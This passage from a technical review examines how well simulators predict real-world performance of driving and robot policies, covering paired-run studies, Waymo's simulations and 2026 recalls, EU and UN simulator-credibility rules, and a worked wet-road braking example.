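| Correlation | With 781 extra simulated runs | With unlimited simulated runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 870 | 13,800 |
| 0.9 | 443 | 726 |
| 0.7 | 236 | 271 |
| 0.5 | 175 | 184 |
| 0.07 | 139 | 139 |

When simulated and road scores have a correlation of 0.7 or less, running more simulations adds little. Making the simulator's errors consistent or doing more road runs would help more.

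The correlation of 0.995 may overstate how well simulated scores predict road scores. The simulator rebuilds each scene from a recorded drive, and the closest distance depends heavily on where the other vehicles were. If a queue of cars stood beside the test car, the distance would be small both on the road and in simulation, almost regardless of how the policy drove. The other road measure, distance from the lane centre, depends more on the policy, and its variance at intersections still fell by 81.7%. Luo and colleagues don't report a road result for a measure such as hard braking, which depends on the policy's moment-to-moment decisions.

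The method can also combine closed-loop and open-loop simulation. In scenes near long vehicles on the nuPlan benchmark, 350 closed-loop runs supplemented by open-loop results were as informative as 715 closed-loop runs alone. Open-loop scores ranked different models poorly in the Lao Siji comparison, but here they only have to indicate which scenes are hard for one policy.

### When the simulator hardly helps

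In another test from the same paper, simulated scores barely predicted real ones. A four-legged robot, controlled by a policy trained with reinforcement learning in simulation, had to follow a commanded velocity in each two-second run. Its error was the difference between its actual velocity and the commanded one. Over 200 paired runs, the correlation between real and simulated errors was only 0.07. Adding 400 more simulated runs reduced the variance of the estimate of real error by 0.3%, less than one extra real run would have.

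The low correlation means only that the simulated errors didn't reliably show which runs the real robot would do badly in; the simulator's average error may still have been accurate. Luo and colleagues then trained a small network to predict the real error from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the training used 50 of the 200 pairs, so the variance fell by only about 6%. Luo and colleagues say that doing as well without simulation would take 38% more real tests, but that figure ignores the pairs used for training.

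The method estimates averages, and even a high correlation doesn't let it measure rare crashes. If none of the 138 road runs included a crash, $F$ would be zero in every pair. The best $\beta$ would then also be zero, and the method would estimate a crash rate of zero even if the policy had crashed in dozens of the extra simulations.

The extra scenes must also be the same kind as the road scenes. If engineers mostly simulate difficult scenes, the method will treat the road runs as unusually easy and correct for a difference that the engineers created. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which arises because developers often favor interesting or dangerous situations when they collect data.

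All the pairs from the real car came from one policy, so a developer would need new pairs to check whether the correlation still held after a major change. The simulator is internal, which makes the result hard for outsiders to repeat.

### Choosing between policies

In the master's thesis *Sim-to-Sim-to-Real*, Buitenweg (2025) tested whether policies rank in the same order in simulation as on a real robot, using Duckietown, a model town for small wheeled robots. Buitenweg trained 20 lane-following policies in CARLA with PPO, then tested them in CARLA, in Gym-Duckietown, a much simpler simulator, and on a real robot. Each policy drove ten trials on the robot and controlled only the steering.

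All eight policies that used colour images completed every lap in CARLA, so its scores gave no basis for choosing between them, even though their success rates on the robot ranged from 0% to 80%. Gym-Duckietown's scores were more useful. Their correlation with the robot's scores was 0.80 for the eight policies with colour images, 0.41 for eight with greyscale images, and 0.89 for four with labelled images.

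These correlations are fragile because there were so few policies. Without the best policy, the 0.80 correlation drops to about 0.53. The 0.89 correlation is even less reliable, since three of the four policies had the same success rate on the robot. Ten trials are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. A policy that succeeds in five of them could have a true rate anywhere from 19% to 81%.

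Two likely reasons the simpler simulator was more useful are that it copied the layout of the real test track and that the policies hadn't trained in it. The thesis can't separate the effects of the two, but one result suggests that the second matters. A policy trained in Gym-Duckietown itself on greyscale images completed 84% of its laps there but only 10% on the robot.

In *DriveEnv-NeRF*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) tried to predict success on a real road by reconstructing that road from video. They trained camera-based policies with reinforcement learning, tested them in the reconstruction under lighting not used in training, and then ran them on a wheeled robot. The table gives the success rates for policies trained in the reconstruction.

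| Task | Lighting during training | In training | In the reconstruction, new lighting | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | Fixed | 100% | 19% | 0% |
| Straight road | Varied | 99% | 98% | 80% |
| Right turn | Fixed | 100% | 95% | 67% |
| Right turn | Varied | 100% | 100% | 83% |

The training scores were almost identical, so they did not help predict the real results. The tests with new lighting ranked all four policies correctly but overstated their success rates by 17 to 28 percentage points. If that bias proved consistent, a developer could correct for it.

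Four results are too few to show that the pattern is consistent. The number of real runs is also unclear, because the paper reports ten per experiment, which can't produce a success rate of 67% or 83%. Policies trained on ordinary rendered images succeeded in more than half of their tests in an ordinary simulator but failed every real run.

### Predicting individual failures

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared individual test results from 642 one-lap runs, half with a 1:16-scale car on an indoor track and half in a simulated copy. They distorted the camera images during each lap, for example with blur, fog or changes in brightness. Each result got a severity score of zero for a clean lap and a higher score the earlier the car left the track, with a large penalty if it didn't recover.

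The severity was the same in 165 of the 285 pairs with ordinary image distortions, higher on the real car in 76, and higher in simulation in 44. Blur caused the clearest difference, with the car leaving the track without recovering in 36 of 75 simulated runs and 57 of 75 real ones.

The simulator exaggerated the effect of adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to make a network steer the wrong way. The simulated car did worse than the real car in 16 of the 36 pairs with these attacks, and the real car did worse in none. Stocco and colleagues suspect that natural noise in real images makes the attacks less effective. A single correction for the simulator's bias would not have worked, because the bias went in opposite directions for the two kinds of test.

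The researchers trained each of three network designs twice to imitate a human driver, once on simulator images and once on images from the real track. The networks tested in the simulator and on the track therefore weren't exactly the same, and some of the differences in results may come from training rather than from the simulator.

It still shows that comparing only steering commands can make a simulator look more accurate than it is. During normal driving, the distributions of simulated and real steering commands were statistically indistinguishable, but the distributions of the cars' positions on the track differed.

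Stocco and colleagues also looked for a way to reduce the number of real tests. The car passed 86 tests in simulation but failed 25 of them on the real track. For each test, the researchers measured the network's uncertainty in simulation by switching off random parts of it and checking how much its steering changed. Repeating only the more uncertain half of the tests on the real car would have caught 21 of the 25 failures and saved about 13 hours. They set the cutoff using the same tests, so it might work less well on new ones.

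*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) tested a similar small car in four ways to find out which part of a simulator causes such differences. The first test was fully simulated. In the second, the real car drove on a real track but received simulated sensor data. In the third, the car used its own camera and depth sensor, and software inserted virtual obstacles into their data. The fourth test was fully real.

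Across hundreds of tests of a small indoor car, simulated sensing changed the car's behaviour more than simulated motion did. Tests that added virtual obstacles to real sensor data came closest to the fully real tests. Developers could use this approach to test whether a policy stops for a pedestrian without putting anyone at risk. The ranking of these methods may not hold for a full-size car in an emergency, because tests of a small car indoors provide little information about tyre forces at road speeds.

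### Pairing runs with full-size vehicles

Paired tests are much harder on public roads. In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt 15 Beijing intersections in CARLA and filled them with traffic from 800 recorded scenes. They did not test any driving model on a real car under controlled conditions, mainly because nobody can make the same cars, cyclists and pedestrians repeat their movements for each model. Directing traffic to do so would have endangered other road users. They would also have had to fit each model to a car's computer, sensors and controls.

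Researchers trained a vehicle detector on their simulated data, and it scored 0.632 on simulated images but only 0.129 on nuScenes, a dataset of real driving. A detector trained on nuScenes scored 0.591 on that dataset. The researchers point out that detectors also lose accuracy between real datasets recorded with different cameras, so simulation does not explain the whole drop.

Developers can avoid having to repeat traffic by doing the road run first and then rebuilding it in simulation, as Luo and colleagues did. Waabi, a Canadian company that develops driverless lorries, uses the same approach. In *Simulator realism*, Waabi's founder and chief executive, Urtasun (2025), reports the company's own realism score of 99.7% for its simulator, Waabi World.

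Waabi runs the same version of its driving software in both versions of a scene and compares the lorry's two paths:

$$\text{realism} = \left(1 - \text{average relative distance}\right) \times 100$$

Urtasun makes a good case for comparing simulated and real runs one by one. A lorry might brake hard equally often in both, but for different reasons, such as pieces of tyre on a real motorway and falsely detected pedestrians in a simulated crowd. The overall statistics would match even though the simulator was wrong about when the lorry brakes.

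But the score is less demanding than it sounds. According to TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, it means that after a lorry travels 30 metres, its simulated position is within 10 centimetres of the real one. Each comparison lasts about 20 seconds, in which a lorry at motorway speed covers 600 metres. If the score divides the error by the distance travelled, as the example suggests, a simulated lorry that missed a lane change would finish only 3.5 metres out of place, an error of about 0.6%. In Waabi's five published examples, which scored 99.0% to 99.8%, the simulated lorry made the same manoeuvre as the real one, but a high score doesn't guarantee this.

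Urtasun calls the result "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator reproduces real driving. The post doesn't give the number of paired tests or the spread of the scores, although TTNews mentions many thousands of short comparisons. Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at the rival company Wayve, told TTNews that 99.7% was a strong result but that its significance was unclear without technical details. For validation, it would be more useful to know how often the real lorry braked hard or came too close to another vehicle when the simulated one did not.

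## Deployed fleets and the rules for trusting a simulator

Companies that run driverless cars can't wait for a full set of paired tests before every software release. They have to decide whether the evidence from simulation, test tracks and roads is good enough, and in some countries an authority has to agree. Waymo has published parts of its method for making this decision. European and UN rules describe how a manufacturer should show that its simulator is credible, but mostly let the manufacturer set the required accuracy.

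### How Waymo uses simulation before a release

*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021) used simulation to rerun 72 fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with Waymo's driving system. In 52 runs, the system replaced the driver who started the conflict, and no crash followed. In another 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It avoided 82% of those crashes and made another 10% less severe.

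The first result is not surprising, because a car that obeys speed limits and traffic lights rarely starts this kind of crash. The second result is more informative. A follow-up study made the comparison harder by also simulating an attentive, unimpaired human in the responding role. The simulated human avoided 62.5% of the crashes, and Waymo's system avoided 75%.

However, human crashes are a biased sample for testing an automated system. Many involve drunk or speeding drivers, and they leave out situations that people usually handle well but software may not, such as a row of cones across a lane.

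*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a wider set of tests, in which another road user starts a conflict and the car has to brake or swerve urgently. Waymo compares its system's collisions and serious injuries with those of the same attentive model driver. All the scored runs are simulated, some from sensor data that Waymo recorded on a test track or public roads and others from simulated sensor data. The track data provides realistic inputs, but the simulator still computes the scored outcome after the car starts to brake. Outsiders would need paired error figures like those in Sim2Val to judge that outcome, and the same applies to scenes from the newer Waymo World Model.

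These tests are only part of a release decision. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo uses a set of metrics to review whether the system is ready, then monitors whether it meets them on the road. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) summarises a later version of the process, in which Waymo treats its acceptance criteria as predictions until deployment. The process includes a "case credibility assessment", which examines the whole safety argument and is broader than a credibility assessment of a simulator.

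Waymo's safety papers assess the complete driving system and don't report how much of it was learned by reinforcement learning. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the policies in the earlier sections, most of which drive with far fewer safeguards.

### Two recalls in 2026

Waymo recalled its driving software twice in the spring and summer of 2026. The filings are public because manufacturers must report safety defects to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

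NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted on 6 May, covers 3,791 vehicles. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive if fast roads were likely to flood. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report, and NHTSA told it to submit an amended report describing that remedy.

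The second recall covers 3,871 vehicles that can drive on freeways without a driver. Waymo filed it on 17 June and amended it on 2 July. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving after both sets of events. By 29 June, it had updated all the affected driverless vehicles with software that detects construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one.

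The cause field is blank in both filings. The construction filing's defect description does give an immediate explanation: the system gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The flood filing states only that the car may slow but not stop. Detection evidently worked in the April event, so the fault was somewhere in the response.

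Neither filing mentions simulation, so the recalls are not evidence that Waymo's simulator was inaccurate. Waymo may never have simulated these situations, and even a perfect simulator would not have helped with a flooded road if no test included one. Or Waymo may have simulated them correctly but accepted the wrong behaviour as a pass. Lambertenghi and colleagues similarly note that agreement between simulation and reality is only one part of the assessment, because the choice of scenarios and the pass criteria also limit what a test can show.

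### How a credibility assessment works

A credibility assessment is a documented argument that a simulator is accurate enough for a stated use. The most detailed legal requirements for one are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU. Voluntary guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) explains how to carry out the assessment, and borrows much of its method from NASA and the European aviation regulator.

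The manufacturer first states the intended use, describing the simulator, the purpose of the tests, the road conditions they cover and the assumptions behind each model. The JRC distinguishes four levels of use. At the lowest, engineers use the simulator only to develop the system or become familiar with it, and the results do not count towards approval. At the second, they use it to find the most critical physical tests. At the third, simulated results count for part of the test range, and at the highest they replace physical tests.

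The assessment has to be more thorough when a wrong result could cause more harm or when the decision relies more on the simulator. On the NASA scale that the JRC adapts, a simulator has the most influence when there are no test data for the real system or a similar one and no other simulation to compare it with, and the least when there are plenty of real data. This is sensible but awkward for developers, because the simulator needs the strongest evidence when physical evidence is hardest to get.

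The rules also cover management of the models, data and people. The manufacturer has to keep every simulator version it used for certification and be able to trace each result to the version that produced it. It also has to record where its measurements came from, since a model fitted to inaccurate measurements can't be more accurate than they are. The people who run and check the simulator need suitable training. On the JRC's scale from 0 to 4, a simulator nearly identical to the previous release scores 4 for continuity, and one with major changes scores 1. A neural simulator retrained on new recordings might well score near the bottom.

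Verification checks that the program solves its own equations correctly. Engineers can shorten the time step until the answer stops changing, or compare the program's output with a known exact solution. A slightly longer time step made the Yas Marina racing simulator oscillate, for example. The manufacturer also has to search for inputs that make the simulator behave unrealistically. This search should catch values like SceneFactory's friction coefficient of 0.001 in heavy rain.

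Verification includes a sensitivity analysis, in which engineers change each parameter slightly and measure the effect on the result. This shows which parameters they must calibrate most carefully.

Validation then compares the simulator with the real world. The manufacturer chooses measures, such as the detection rate, the car's position over time or the moment it starts braking, and sets limits on how far the simulated values may differ from the real ones. It can validate the sensor, vehicle and environment models separately, in combination or as a complete system, and the EU text requires "one or more" of these. The UN's earlier *New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM) Guidelines* (UNECE, 2022) also recommend comparing virtual and physical tests. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, manufacturers following these guidelines should justify any use of the simulator beyond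 the scenarios in which they validated it.

The last step is to estimate the uncertainty of the results. Errors can come from the measurements, the fitted parameters or the structure of the model. Engineers can draw many plausible parameter values at random, run the simulator with each and see how widely the results spread. If the spread is large, the manufacturer has to add a safety margin. Uncertainty about the model's structure is harder to measure. The regulation suggests comparing different models, but this misses any error they share.

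The manufacturer documents all this in a "simulation handbook". The approval authority has to assess the handbook and may run its own physical tests. If the authority is satisfied, its assessment defines the only conditions in which simulated results can support approval.

### The rules in December 2026

In the EU, approval can't rest on simulation alone. The authority must also conduct or witness a minimum set of track and road tests that match the vehicle's operating conditions. The tests include a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h, a car cutting in, a lead vehicle braking at 6 m/s² or harder, and roadworks marked with signs and cones. A driving system with Waymo's construction-zone fault would therefore face at least one relevant test, though the result could depend on how the cones were laid out.

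The EU still limits most driverless vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type per year, according to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). This amendment lifts the limit only for automated valet parking, where cars drive themselves at up to 30 km/h.

As of early December 2026, a UN regulation on automated driving systems was close to taking effect. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted it on 24 June 2026. UN News (2026) expected it to enter into force about a month later, but the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

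The UN regulation requires a driving system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers must show this through simulation, track tests and real-world trials. According to the meeting records in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation relies less on fixed pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of vehicles in use, and a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe).

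The United States and China are not parties to the 1958 agreement behind this regulation, but both have supported a parallel UN text called a global technical regulation. Countries put it into effect through their own laws. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) records a June proposal for that text to require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

| Jurisdiction | Position in early December 2026 | What it means for simulation |
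|---|---|---|
| EU | Regulation in force since 2022, amended in March 2026 | Can support approval after a credibility assessment, but never alone |
| UN regulation | Adopted in June 2026, not yet in force | One of three kinds of evidence, with track and road tests |
| United States | Supports the UN work; said in January that it would publish the draft global text for public comment | Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator can act on defects afterwards |
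| China | Supports the UN work; described a national regulation based on the draft global text | National rules with additional, more detailed provisions |

Some of the detail on simulation is still under discussion. UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) records that participants at a May 2026 UN workshop on virtual vehicle testing in general listed credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the points that still needed agreement. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) contains draft guidance on the evidence manufacturers should provide under the automated-driving rules.

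### Emergency braking on a wet road

An example shows what these rules would require in practice. Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 50 km/h on a wet street when a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead. If the car takes $t$ seconds to detect the pedestrian and start braking, its stopping distance from speed $v$ is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

In the simulator, with a friction coefficient $\mu$ of 0.6 and a reaction delay of 0.5 seconds, the car stops after 23.3 metres, so the policy passes. If the real friction coefficient is 0.5, the car needs 26.6 metres and hits the pedestrian at about 14 km/h. If the friction is right but the real car takes 0.2 seconds longer to react, it hits the pedestrian at about 13 km/h.

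The manufacturer therefore has to validate more than the tyres. The table shows how it could apply the EU's steps to this case.

| Part of the simulator | What the manufacturer has to check | Suitable physical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tyres and road surface | Available friction at different speeds, water depths and tread depths | Stops with an instrumented car on a wet track whose friction has been measured |
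| Brakes | Delay, build-up of force, anti-lock control and the effect of load | The same stops, with the car empty and fully loaded |
| Camera, lidar and radar | Distance and time at which the system detects a pedestrian through rain and spray | Recordings of a pedestrian target in real or artificial rain, by day and at night |
| Pedestrian | When people step out, how fast they walk and whether they stop | Recorded pedestrians in wet weather |
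| Complete system | When braking starts, where the car stops and any impact speed | Paired runs on the wet track with a soft target |

The regulation gives steering, braking and powertrain, but not tyres, as examples of what a vehicle model contains. The rules for physical tests, however, require the test site's friction to match the vehicle's operating conditions. The manufacturer has to demonstrate that the car stays under control in weather that the authority doesn't test. Simulation is an obvious way to do this, so much of the evidence for control on wet roads may have to come from the simulator.

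Testing only the complete system could hide errors that cancel out. For example, the simulator's friction coefficient might be too high, at 0.6 instead of the real 0.5, while the simulated car's reaction time is too long, at 0.74 seconds instead of the real 0.5.

| Speed | Simulated stopping distance | Real stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 12.1 m | 11.2 m |
| 50 km/h | 26.7 m | 26.6 m |
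| 80 km/h | 58.4 m | 61.5 m |

The simulator's stopping distance is almost exactly right at 50 km/h but 3 metres too short at 80 km/h, because braking distance grows with the square of speed, while the distance covered during the delay grows only in proportion to speed. Separate tests of the brakes and the sensors would reveal both errors. The EU text lets the manufacturer choose which combinations to validate, so an authority would have to ask for those tests.

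The sensitivity analysis for this case would rank friction above delay, because a friction coefficient 10% lower adds about 1.8 metres to the stop from 50 km/h, while a delay 10% longer adds 0.7 metres. The uncertainty step would then be to estimate how much friction varies on real wet streets. If it ranges from 0.5 to 0.7, the stopping distance ranges from 21.0 to 26.6 metres, so a single simulated pass at 0.6 is not enough.

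A test with perfect perception would leave out much of the delay. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that the virtual tests of Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, permit idealised perception within a specified procedure that also includes physical checks. Idealised perception may be reasonable for testing the braking response alone, but such a test would provide little evidence of whether the car can detect a pedestrian in the rain.

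### Who sets the accuracy threshold

The EU regulation sets no maximum error for a simulator. The manufacturer defines the threshold in its own analysis and must justify it as acceptable for the purpose of the test. The obvious objection is that a company seeking approval could choose a lenient threshold, or a measure on which its simulator happens to do well.

The regulation's wording makes this worse because it uses the term "correlation threshold", presumably to mean agreement in general. A simulator that stopped the car exactly 3 metres too early in every test would correlate perfectly with reality. It could still help Sim2Val estimate an average, but unless someone corrected the bias, it would be dangerous to use for deciding whether the car stops before reaching a pedestrian.

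The JRC replies that there are too many kinds of virtual test to set meaningful thresholds for all of them. The braking example supports this. When the pedestrian is 25 metres away, the simulated car stops with 1.7 metres to spare, so an error of 3 metres reverses the result. When the pedestrian is 40 metres away, the same error does not affect the result. A universal limit of 3 metres would be too loose for the first case, and a limit of 1 metre would be needlessly strict for the second.

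This is a good argument against applying one threshold to every use, but it isn't a reason to let the manufacturer choose the threshold. An authority could require the manufacturer to derive each threshold from the safety margin in the test and to fix it before seeing the comparison data. The authority could also choose some of the validation scenarios itself. Lambertenghi and colleagues similarly call for protocols that tie the acceptance criteria to a particular claim and the conditions in which it applies.

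Even a well-chosen threshold would not link simulator error to the risk of a crash. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that engineers lack rigorous ways to convert a level of fidelity into a measurable safety risk. A car could pass every scenario in a test catalogue, and its crash rate per mile would still be unknown. Practitioners interviewed at several companies for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) also said it was hard to define when a system is safe enough, and none reported a generally effective solution.

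For this reason, the rules also require evidence after approval. In the EU, manufacturers have to report safety-critical events without delay and submit a yearly report showing that the vehicles' performance on the road is consistent with the assessment before their release. If cars already carrying passengers brake later in the rain than the simulator predicted, these data could reveal it, provided that the manufacturer records road conditions and compares them with its simulations.
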